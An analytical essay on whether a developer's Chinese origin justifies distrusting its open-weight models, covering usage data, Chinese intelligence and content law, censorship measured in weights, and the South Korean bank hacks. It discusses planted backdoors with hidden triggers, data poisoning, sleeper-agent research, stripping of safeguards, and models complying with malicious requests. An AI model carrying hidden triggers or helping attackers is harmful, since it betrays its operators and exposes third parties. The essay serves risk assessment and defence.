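# Is a Developer's Country of Origin a Sound Reason to Distrust Its Open-Weight AI Models?

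## What does it mean to distrust a model because of where it was made?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Several of the most widely used open-weight language models come from Chinese companies, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Zhipu's GLM. Many Western organizations refuse to use them. *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, a May 2025 article in the newsletter Interconnects, described companies that barred Qwen and DeepSeek even from their own machines, but acknowledged that the evidence for how common this was amounted to hearsay.

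Buyers who refuse a model usually do so because of its origin, meaning the country whose law and government have power over the developer that trained it. They cannot observe whether a particular model will harm them, so they use origin as a proxy, since they can see where a company is based.

### How many people use Chinese open-weight models

Nobody has a total, because a downloaded file does not report back to anyone. The existing figures measure quite different things.

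The most careful count of model use covers scientific research and does not measure use by banks or software firms. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched about 21 million full-text articles and identified 157,446, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that used a language model as a research instrument or studied one. Among the 2026 papers that relied on a single model family, 22.0 percent used Qwen and 3.0 percent used DeepSeek, compared with 8.6 percent for Llama, the open-weight family of the American company Meta. Chinese families made up 60.5 percent of the open-weight use in that group, or a little over a quarter of all its papers. Among papers that compared several families, Qwen appeared almost as often as OpenAI's GPT (62.1 percent of papers against 64.6). Much of this use is by researchers at Chinese institutions. By Dunivin's adjusted estimate for 2026,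 37.1 percent of papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2 percent of papers with no visible link to China.

In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) writes that Chinese models went from 1 percent of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 percent by the end of 2025, and that Qwen has passed 700 million downloads. He does not define a workload, so the first number is hard to compare with any other. The second does not measure how many people use Qwen, because one company's automated system may download the same file a thousand times, while another company may download it once and serve a million customers.

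The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months of 2026 on a joint investigation, with documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool. The committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the economy and that much of this use was hard to track. This is the best available statement about use by American businesses, but it doesn't include a figure.

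### What a downloaded model reveals

Where a user's data goes depends on who runs the model. With a hosted model, the user's text goes to a server run by the developer or another provider. Fedasiuk points out that a single request to DeepSeek's own service for its V3 model could send up to 100,000 words of code, documents and earlier conversation to servers in China. With a self-hosted model, users run the weights on machines they control. The weights are a long list of numbers with no channel back to the developer, so the developer learns nothing when someone runs them. American cloud companies also commonly host Chinese models, in which case the data goes to the cloud company.

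Having a model's weights still leaves much about it hidden. Developers often publish the weights but withhold the training data, the training code and the rules they used to filter the data, as Dunivin notes in distinguishing open weights from open science. An engineer also cannot tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, as a programmer might by reading the source code of an ordinary program, and so has to run the model and observe it.

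Testing of this kind works well for ordinary faults, which show up across many similar inputs, but badly for a fault confined to a rare input. If a model recognizes 100,000 different tokens (the words and word fragments it reads), there are 10^50 possible prompts ten tokens long. A laboratory that ran a billion tests would cover one part in 10^41 of them. Most of those prompts are nonsense, and most of the sensible ones resemble something a tester has tried, but someone who wanted to hide a behavior would choose a prompt that doesn't.

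Suppose a developer releases a model that writes sound code, except that when a request mentions one particular electricity company, the code omits a check on who may log in. This is planted behavior, also called a backdoor, which is harmful behavior that someone deliberately trained into a model and concealed. The company's name is the trigger, the input or circumstance that sets the behavior off. A tester who does not know the name sees only sound code. Even the electricity company may notice nothing odd, because competent programmers forget that check too.

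Intent is part of the definition. The same bad code would be a defect if it came from a model whose training had gone wrong, and a buyer who found the hole in the login page could not easily tell whether it was deliberate.

### Four different worries

"Distrust" covers at least four worries about Chinese models, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The electricity company example concerns deliberate sabotage. Political slant is a separate worry, that a model may evade questions about Chinese politics or lean toward official positions. China's content rules give developers a publicly known reason to train it that way. Interconnects suggested in 2025 that companies' main fear was slant in a loose sense, the influence of Chinese values on Western business systems, ahead of any security flaw in the model itself.

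Another concern is weak safeguards, because some developers train their models less thoroughly than others to refuse dangerous requests. Fedasiuk cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a United States government body, in which DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used common tricks for getting round refusals. Comparable American models complied with 8 percent. R1 dates from January 2025, and the figure may not hold for DeepSeek's newer models. Weak safeguards usually harm the people a user decides to attack, rather than the user.

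Nationality explains only part of this worry. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that enough fine-tuning, which means further training on new data, can undo any model's safeguards, and that users can switch off external filters. They cite an American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with over 3 million downloads a month, as an example of a release that nobody can take back. The House committees put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's latest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing. If a Chinese developer trained its models to refuse as firmly as an American developer's, removing the safeguards would cost somewhat more but would still be possible.

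The remaining worry is dependence on a supplier who may stop supplying, even if nothing is wrong with the model. The chairmen of the House committees compare Chinese AI to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen also note that newer Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

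### The South Korean bank breaches

Between late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several South Korean financial institutions. Shinhan Bank lost data on about 25,000 customers and Yegaram Savings Bank on about 40,000 people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*. At one bank, the intruder got in through a service that let loan brokers check the progress of an application.

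CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity firm, traced the campaign to a server running ARTEX, an open-source tool that automates penetration testing (probing a network for weaknesses). A Chinese security engineer had published ARTEX earlier in the year. The tool connects to a separate AI model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. The attacker's copy ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, a coding tool from the American company Anthropic, and asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data.

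It is still unclear who attacked the South Korean banks. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a financially motivated Chinese speaker, but The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reported that neither the person's identity nor the full extent of the breaches had been confirmed. Logpresso, a Seoul security firm, later connected a Telegram account from CrowdStrike's findings to a Chinese group that floods websites with traffic for paying clients. It warned in The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group* that this connection did not establish who had carried out the hacks. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, cautioned against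 blaming China because of a Chinese-language tool, since anyone can download and modify some of these models.

How much damage AI caused is also uncertain. South Korea's Financial Services Commission counted 40 leaks at 37 firms since September 30, with more than 470,000 records exposed (*Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms*, The Korea Times, 2026). That total covers the whole financial sector and does not separate out the incidents involving ARTEX.

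The House chairmen call the South Korean case an early warning. It is a fair warning about weak safeguards, but it has no bearing on sabotage. By every account, the DeepSeek model worked for the attacker who operated it, whereas a sabotaged model works against its operator. The attacker didn't need any of the banks to have installed DeepSeek, so a rule against Chinese models inside the banks would not have stopped the attack. It is unclear from press accounts whether the attacker ran DeepSeek's weights or paid for a hosted service, so it isn't certain that the attack depended on open weights.

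### Which worries vanish with self-hosting

Self-hosting removes the fear that a Chinese company, or a government behind it, will read the user's data. Fedasiuk treats this danger separately, as intelligence collection, and it comes from using the hosted service. But companies increasingly let models run code and operate other software, and a model with those permissions can send out whatever the network allows. An engineer who wants full protection has to run the model on their own machine and also close off its network access.

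Of the four worries, only dependence shrinks when a model's weights are open. Casper and colleagues observe that once copies of an open-weight model exist, no one can reliably stop people from using them. A company can therefore keep using the version it has, whatever Beijing decides. It risks losing only later versions and the terms on which it has been getting them.

Slant and planted behavior are part of the weights, so they remain when a company hosts the model itself. Self-hosting does reduce the risk of sabotage a little, because the developer cannot change the copy after it is downloaded or see who is using it, and anything harmful must already be in the file. A company can also add filters to its own copy to address weak safeguards, but it cannot control the copy on an attacker's machine.

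### The evidence of sabotage so far

The public argument that Chinese developers sabotage their open-weight models rests on what they could do, and it lacks a confirmed example. Interconnects wrote in May 2025 that "we have no evidence of PRC tampering." Eleven months later, Fedasiuk put poisoned models first among the threats he discussed, but named no Chinese release in which anyone had found a deliberate backdoor. He cites a security firm's count of 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. But anybody can upload to Hugging Face, so these files are not evidence that Alibaba or DeepSeek trained something harmful into its weights.

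The American government's most detailed public accusation is about copying. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. If true, this gives the American companies a grievance but does not make the resulting models dangerous to run. The House committees come closer to alleging sabotage. They found that the behavior and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect," though this is again a statement about what is possible. The committees also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so the public record may be incomplete.

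How much the lack of a known case should reassure a buyer depends on how likely researchers were to find one. Suppose a buyer starts with a 5 percent suspicion that a certain model contains planted behavior, and let *d* be the chance that somebody would have exposed it by now if it were there. If nobody has, the suspicion should fall to 0.05(1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.05*d*). If *d* is 90 percent, the result is about 0.5 percent, and the lack of a known case is very reassuring. If *d* is 10 percent, the result is about 4.5 percent, and the buyer has learned almost nothing. The 5 percent is invented for illustration, but two experimental results suggest that *d* is low.

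Anthropic reported in 2024 that behavior its researchers had planted in test models survived standard safety training. Later safety training by a developer or customer therefore does not guarantee that it will remove such behavior. Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers found that they could use fairly simple measurements of such a model's internal activity to detect when it was about to misbehave. However, they had built the models themselves and knew they were compromised, which made their task much easier than examining a stranger's model without knowing whether there is anything to find.

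The other result, which Fedasiuk also cites, comes from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and others in 2025. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a behavior in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The behavior was harmless, a burst of gibberish, and today's leading models are far larger, so it is an open question whether so few documents could plant something as subtle as weak code for one customer. A developer that controls all of its own training data can use as many poisoned documents as it likes, so the finding matters more for how small a trace an inspector might have to look for. It is also a reason not to use nationality as a test, since an outsider who slips documents into an American developer's data could compromise an American model.

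There are reasons to put *d* above zero. Anyone can study open weights for as long as they like, the developer cannot withdraw them, and independent researchers have done a good deal of safety research on DeepSeek's R1 in particular. Interconnects said it was "very likely that the current models are very safe" but that Chinese companies could not fully convince Western ones without releasing their training data. Even releasing the data might not be enough, because an inspector would need to find perhaps 250 documents among trillions of tokens.

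## Can Chinese law compel a developer to sabotage its model?

People who distrust Chinese developers on principle often cite a 2017 law that they say requires Chinese companies to help the country's intelligence services on request. They argue that a developer told to sabotage its model would therefore have to obey.

Whether that is right depends on what "help" means. Officials might ask a developer to hand over information it already holds, to keep quiet about something it knows, or to alter its product to harm foreign users. Williams (2020), in *Beyond Huawei and TikTok*, described American concerns about Chinese technology companies as hard to break down into discrete security risks. With open-weight models, though, the first request is easy to separate from the others, because a developer has no data to hand over on people who run its weights on their own machines. Those users still have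 to worry about an altered product and about secrecy that would keep them from learning of it.

### What the National Intelligence Law requires

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law," and to keep any secrets they learn about that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies, when they carry out intelligence work according to law, require organizations and citizens to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation," in the translation by China Justice Observer (2020).

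Three kinds of agency hold this power: the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, an analysis published by the Government of Canada, points out that military intelligence answers only to the Central Military Commission. A developer could therefore get requests from services with separate chains of command.

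Neither article defines "support". The more specific powers mostly concern access. Under Article 16, officers with approval and credentials may enter restricted places, question people, and examine or take files and objects. Under Article 17, they may requisition an organization's vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, and set up their own equipment on site, but they must return or restore everything afterwards and pay for losses. Article 12 also allows the agencies to form cooperative relationships and commission work, so they could enlist a willing developer without compulsion.

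The law plainly covers handing over information, so an officer could demand a copy of a developer's training data, its internal test results or the records of its hosted chatbot. The law also plainly requires secrecy. Under Article 29, someone who leaks state secrets about intelligence work faces up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the leak is a crime.

China's National Intelligence Law does not mention altering a product. A reader has to infer the power to order it, either by counting the poisoning of training data as "necessary assistance" or by counting a computing cluster among the premises that officers may requisition. Neither reading is absurd, and a government that wanted this power would have little reason to advertise it. But people who cite Article 7 as if it settled the matter usually leave out the inference.

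The law also restricts the agencies. Article 8 requires them to respect human rights and protect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organizations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets. Article 27 lets anyone report an abuse to another state authority, which must investigate promptly and must not allow retaliation. The article does not mention a court, however, or let a company delay complying while its complaint is pending.

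Under Article 28 of the National Intelligence Law, people who obstruct lawful intelligence work face workplace discipline, a warning, up to 15 days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution. It is unclear whether simply declining a request counts as obstruction. Under the 2014 Counterespionage Law, organizations had to provide relevant information during an espionage investigation and "may not refuse to do so," according to China Justice Observer. Chinese legislators therefore already had wording that forbade refusal, which they had applied to information, but they left it out of the National Intelligence Law three years later.

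The 2018 amendment does not affect any of this. The National People's Congress revised six laws in a single decision that April. In its amended Chinese text of the National Intelligence Law, the only visible change is that two departments were added to a list of bodies that help resettle people who have served the intelligence agencies. The Japanese trade agency JETRO still listed 2018 as the latest amendment in its March 2026 translation of the law, *中華人民共和国国家情報法*.

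### Technical support, data and software flaws

The Cybersecurity Law comes closer to requiring a developer to alter its product. Article 30 requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to police and national security agencies for lawful activities that protect national security or investigate crimes. (Older commentary calls this Article 28 because the October 2025 amendment, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates, renumbered the articles.) Technical support means work by engineers, which goes beyond handing over records. The obvious uses are unlocking an account or recording traffic on a service. A developer is a network operator when it runs a chatbot, but it is less clearly one when it uploads model weights to a foreign website.

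The same law also contains the best textual argument against compelled sabotage. Article 24 forbids providers of network products and services to install malicious programs, and requires them to tell users promptly about security defects they discover. Article 50 extends the ban to application software from anyone. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or if harm results, the fine is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,400 to $73,500). It can reach 10 million yuan when the consequences are exceptionally severe, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. An agency that told a developer to plant a login flaw would be ordering something that looks illegal under Chinese law.

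This protection has gaps that matter to foreign buyers. Article 2 limits the law to networks within China, so the ban may not help an American electricity company that runs a Chinese model in its own data center. The ban also may not cover planted behavior, because weights are not a program in the ordinary sense.

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, imposes the clearest duty, which covers only data. When the police or state security organs need data to protect national security or investigate a crime, Article 35 requires them to follow strict approval procedures and requires organizations and individuals to cooperate. A company that refuses faces a fine. The National Security Law of 2015 is more general. According to China Justice Observer's summary, its civic duties include giving evidence, keeping state secrets, and providing "necessary support and assistance" to security,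 police and military organs. To order a company to alter a product, the state would again have to rely on the word "assistance."

American officials have read these laws mainly as a threat to data. The NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence center, warned that they give Beijing wider legal grounds to access data that American firms hold in China. When the Justice Department indicted Huawei in January 2019, the FBI's director said that the Cybersecurity Law requires Chinese companies to give their government access to their data, according to CNAS's *We Can't Tell if Chinese Firms Work for the Party* (2019). This risk to data is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's hosted service but not its downloaded weights.

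Separate rules on software vulnerabilities, also in force since September 2021, require a maker of network products that learns of a security flaw in them to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also restrict publication before a fix is ready, and forbid people to share undisclosed details with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a flaw in Log4j, which is widely used open-source software.

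These requirements for disclosure and silence could hurt foreign users even if nobody orders sabotage. Suppose a developer discovers that its coding model accidentally leaves login checks out of the code it writes whenever a request contains a certain phrase. If the rules apply to model weights, which is uncertain, the developer would have to tell the state within two days. If the ministry passed the report to an intelligence agency, the agency would have a working trigger. The developer could fix the flaw in its next release, but it could not recall the copies already running abroad.

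### Does Article 7 require companies to spy?

Soon after the law passed, Tanner (2017), an American defense analyst, argued in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that earlier statutes had obliged citizens to help defend China against spies, whereas this one obliged them to help with spying itself, under "ill-defined and open-ended" obligations. Others have gone further. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) treats Article 7 as an announcement that the Communist Party would compel citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) told American regulators that the duty applies to a Chinese firm wherever it is physically located. Article 10 gives these readings some support, since it allows agencies to use the necessary means and channels to carry out intelligence work at home and abroad.

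Jeremy Daum disagrees. He is a senior fellow at Yale Law School's China center and the founder of China Law Translate, a website of translated Chinese statutes. In a 2024 essay there, he argued that it is "far from clear" that Article 7 was meant to require people to take an active part in gathering information. He pointed out that the article has no enforcement mechanism, because the penalties apply only to obstruction. And since both the duty and the intelligence work must be "in accordance with law," other statutes limit them, possibly including the one that protects personal information.

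Daum also argued that Article 11, the nearest thing in the law to a definition of intelligence, describes counterintelligence. The law never defines the term itself, but Article 11 tells agencies to collect information about conduct that endangers China's security or interests and involves foreign parties, in order to prevent, stop or punish it. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University took a similar view in the Financial Times, writing that national intelligence work must be defensive.

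Daum's argument from definition is weaker than his argument about enforcement. Article 11 covers harm to China's "interests" as well as its security, and under Article 2 the purposes of intelligence work include informing major national decisions and protecting economic development and "other important national interests." Officials who read those words literally could justify an interest in almost any foreign company's plans. Carlsson (2025) notes in the Swedish policy brief *Kinas underrättelselag* that the related security statutes also define national security broadly. On enforcement, though, nothing in the law's text makes a plain refusal an offense.

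Even Tanner's reading does not cover every kind of sabotage. Intelligence work means finding things out, so a duty to assist it would include altering a product only where the alteration was a means of spying. A coding model that quietly left security holes in foreign companies' software would help spies, so an agency could call building it assistance with intelligence work. The agency would have more trouble saying that about a model built to give hospitals wrong drug doses.

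Huawei offered the fullest defense of the narrow reading. Its Beijing law firm, Zhong Lun, wrote an opinion in May 2018 arguing that the law does not compel "malicious activities" and that such activities would violate the constitution's protection of privacy. Huawei's lawyers also pointed out that the law does not explicitly mention backdoors, according to the Financial Times. Lester Ross, a partner in the Beijing office of the American firm WilmerHale, called that point "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate with Chinese intelligence. Other lawyers told the newspaper that Huawei would find it especially difficult to refuse a request for data stored in China.

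Zhong Lun also argued that the law does not apply to Huawei's foreign subsidiaries or its employees outside China. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling disagreed in January 2019. It concluded that the law applies to all Chinese citizens and could apply to foreign subsidiaries, though it relied on a literal reading of an English translation. This dispute hardly matters for open-weight models, because a developer that trains its models in China has its engineers and computers there, and anything harmful would go into the weights before they left the country.

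Zhong Lun was hardly disinterested. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* reports that the firm's founding and managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary. Huawei then hired the London firm Clifford Chance to review Zhong Lun's opinion, and Huawei's materials in Poland presented the advice as independent legal opinion. But the review carried a disclaimer that it should not be taken as a legal opinion on the application of Chinese law. None of this refutes Zhong Lun's reading of the text, and at least one American legal scholar, Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania, largely supported Huawei's position in a submitted statement.

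### Courts and practical power

In *The Zhong Lun Declaration* (2019), Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, criticized Zhong Lun's opinion for assuming that China has independent courts, according to a summary in Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*. A legal limit protects a company only if someone will enforce it against the agency making the demand. If the Party controls both the agency and the judges, the lack of a statute authorizing the demand is weak evidence that a company could safely refuse it.

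The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission supports Clarke's premise in *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023). It found that the Party uses law "as a tool to wield power, not constrain it," and uses the courts to advance its policies. A harsh verdict was to be expected, since the commission advises Congress on the risks that China poses. Horsley's *Party Leadership and Rule of Law in the Xi Jinping Era* (2019) gives a more qualified and, here, more useful account. It describes a dual system in which an increasingly sophisticated body of law generally protects most people, while the Party deals outside the law with anyone it considers a danger. On this account, a developer suing a supplier over faulty chips could expect an ordinary hearing, but a developer that refused to help the Ministry of State Security probably could not.

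Daum accepts much of this. He acknowledged that a direct request from security officials would be hard to resist meaningfully, and titled his essay *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*. Although he and Clarke read the law's text differently, they disagree far less about what a Chinese company could refuse.

When the FCC (2020), the American communications regulator, designated Huawei a security threat, it cited Chinese laws that oblige the company to cooperate with government requests to use or access its systems. It also cited the Chinese government's "general non-adherence to the law in any event." The second reason makes the first much weaker. A government that ignores its own laws could have made the same demands in 2016, before the National Intelligence Law existed, and repealing Article 7 of that law would give buyers little reassurance.

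The statutes still make a small difference. A junior officer who can cite an article of law will have an easier time with a company's lawyers. The secrecy provisions probably matter most, because they make it riskier to expose an order. China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), an English text of the current statute, defines espionage to include illegally providing state secrets, intelligence or any other document or data related to national security. An engineer who showed a foreign researcher evidence of a planted trigger could face an espionage charge.

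American, British and Australian agencies can also compel companies to help them in secret, so on Clarke's argument the important difference is whether a company can go to a court that might rule against the government. His argument covers what officials could force a company to do, but not whether they would want to or how much influence a large company has with other parts of the state.

### Has China ever forced a company to sabotage a product?

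There appears to be no public case of the Chinese government using any of these laws to make a company alter a product against its foreign users. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that the intelligence law had never been tested. A 2012 congressional investigation of Huawei and its competitor ZTE concluded that Chinese law could oblige them to cooperate with malicious requests, but not that a breach had occurred. Sinopsis notes that China's Foreign Ministry has denied that Chinese institutions require backdoors, though the ministry would presumably deny this even if it were true. The only changes to AI models that China is publicly known to compel are political, since its content rules require developers to control what their chatbots say.

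Secrecy makes the lack of a known case less reassuring. An order to hand over data can stay hidden indefinitely because only the officials and the company know about it, but altering a product leaves a trace in it. Secrecy laws make a leak from inside a developer less likely, but they don't bind foreign researchers who examine the weights, so they don't affect the chance of discovery from outside, which may be small.

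China does write other powers into law. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network, describes a growing set of Chinese legal tools for countering sanctions and export controls, including sweeping regulations on industrial and supply chain security from April 2026. Beijing gains from publishing laws like these because a power can deter foreign governments and companies only if they know about it. Announcing a power to sabotage exports, however, would drive away the customers whose trust the sabotage depended on. The statutes don't mention altering products, which is what one would expect whether or not the state ever intends to order it.

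### If the statute is beside the point

Clarke's argument about compulsion is the stronger one. If the security services made a serious demand with senior political backing, a Chinese developer probably could not refuse by citing the wording of Article 7 or the ban on malicious programs. If so, the reason for distrust is China's political system, in which no independent body can protect a company from the state.

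This reason is broader than the one the statute seemed to provide. It applies to Alibaba, DeepSeek and a start-up with five employees, as well as to companies that make routers or cars, so a buyer cannot use it to choose between two Chinese developers. A developer cannot answer it with a better legal opinion or a public promise, because the concern is that the state could make the developer break its promise.

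The legal dispute over Article 7 does little to establish how likely sabotage is. Let *s* be the chance that the state demands planted behavior in a particular model, and *c* the chance that the developer complies. The risk from compelled sabotage is *s* × *c*, and the dispute is only about *c*. Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 1 in 1,000. If Zhong Lun's view persuades a buyer that a developer could refuse half of such demands, the risk is 1 in 2,000. If Clarke persuades the buyer that no developer could refuse, the risk is 1 in 1,000. In this example, the legal argument can at most double the estimate, while a different view of what the Chinese state wants could change it a hundredfold.

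The state's reach also extends beyond Chinese companies. Article 7 applies to citizens as well as organizations, so an officer could approach a single engineer and forbid her to tell her employer. The NCSC warned in 2023 that the security laws may compel Chinese nationals working for American firms in China to assist with intelligence efforts. An American developer with a research office in Beijing is exposed to some of the same pressure, and a rule based only on the location of a developer's headquarters would not account for it.

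## How do Chinese content and export rules shape the released weights?

China's published rules already require developers to control what AI systems say about politics, apart from anything officials could demand in secret under the National Intelligence Law. The government wrote these rules for services inside China, but they still affect foreign users because developers train political compliance into weights that they also publish abroad.

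### What the rules require

The main regulation is China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values," the Communist Party's official list of national virtues. It also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. Under Article 17, providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if their services could sway public opinion or mobilize people.

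The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, shortened in English to *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), turns these duties into questions and scores. It took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but one of its stated uses is to support the filing process. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

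The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern core socialist values, from inciting subversion to spreading "false and harmful information." Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to services with stricter safety needs, such as medical information. Much of the list would look ordinary in an American company's usage policy.

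Compliance starts with the training data. A developer must sample each source before collecting from it and reject the source if more than 5 percent of its content falls under the first four groups. A foreign news site that reports heavily on Chinese dissidents could fail that test.

The developer then tests the model. An appendix of reference methods describes a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly, that covers all 31 risks and has at least 50 questions for each political or discriminatory risk. At least 90 percent of sampled answers must contain none of the listed risks. The standard applies this threshold to the model's unprocessed output, so a developer has to train the model to comply and cannot reach 90 percent by screening an uncensored model's answers.

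A developer also has to teach its model acceptable answers to some political questions, because refusing them all isn't enough. The appendix describes two further banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second covers China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs," among other subjects. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial guide rather than an official source, testers sample 300 questions from each bank, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample and no more than 5 percent of the second.

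The standard also requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and to deal with any they find. This gives Chinese users some protection against a model that someone else has poisoned, but a foreign buyer can't learn from the requirement whether the state has ever asked a developer for an exception.

It is uncertain how closely developers follow all this. CSET (2025), the Georgetown University center that translated the standard, doubted that companies rushing to release new models would heed such guidelines. But Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, cite reports that China's internet regulator audited models, focusing strongly on politically sensitive questions, and that 238 services completed the filing process in 2024.

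### Do the rules apply to a download abroad?

As written, the rules do not shape the released weights. Neither the Interim Measures nor the standard's requirements mention publishing weights. Article 2 limits the measures to services for the public in mainland China, and exempts companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. This is narrower than Pan and Xu's description, which says the measures require government approval of all Chinese models before release.

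The standard's rules for models that run on a user's device also seem meant for something other than released weights. They require a service to screen its output against a list of keywords, keep safety logs and receive updates whenever the device goes online, none of which a file of weights on Hugging Face does.

China's content rules can still shape a download that they don't legally cover. A developer that runs a chatbot in China has to make its model comply with them, and training a second, uncensored version for foreigners would cost extra. Unless foreign customers demand one, publishing the weights that already comply is cheapest.

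### What survives in self-hosted weights

Hosted services often add a filter outside the model, and downloaded copies don't include it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared answers about Taiwan's status, found that Alibaba's hosted Qwen3 Max returned error messages to sensitive prompts, apparently because a filter blocked the prompts before they reached the model.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), which tested a range of models on questions about company reports, shows the effect of the access route most clearly. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, refused 20 questions as "high risk" through Moonshot's own interface but answered all 20 when the same requests reached Moonshot's servers through an intermediary. Across eight models from Chinese providers, only 18 of 23,736 attempts ended in a lasting refusal,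 usually because the text mentioned a Chinese political leader. A bank using these models to read annual reports would seldom notice the censorship.

The weights themselves can still carry much of this censorship. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that DeepSeek's R1 censors its answers even when users run it privately. They took 96 sensitive categories from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and asked the model 30 new questions about each. R1 censored every answer in 66 categories. The censorship was easy to recognize because R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step when it censored and gave only a refusal or a stock statement.

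Naseh and colleagues also collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 censored but three other models did not treat as harmful. R1 answered 97.3 percent of them with a stock response favorable to China instead of refusing. This is roughly the pattern to expect from a developer that had to avoid both forbidden answers and excessive refusals. R1 appeared before the 2025 standard took effect, but the standard grew out of technical guidance that the same committee published in February 2024.

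The researchers chose these questions because R1 failed them, so the questions can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors political questions in general. They are more useful for comparing models. DeepSeek's V3, released weeks before R1, censored about 13 percent of the same questions. The two models had the same developer and were subject to the same rules, so a buyer who knew only their origin would have badly misjudged one of them.

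The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose neutrality is disputed, instead asks politically sensitive questions in several languages and counts how many of the Party's misleading talking points each answer endorses. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reported that three DeepSeek models echoed four times as many of these talking points as four American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the rates for DeepSeek V3.1 as 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models, so the gap in English was two or three percentage points.

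In its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that December, CAISI (2025) found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set since testing V3.1, so these figures do not show that Kimi was twice as slanted. Buyers have no comparable official measurement of political slant in the newest Chinese models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered capability, security and safeguards, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concentrated on hacking.

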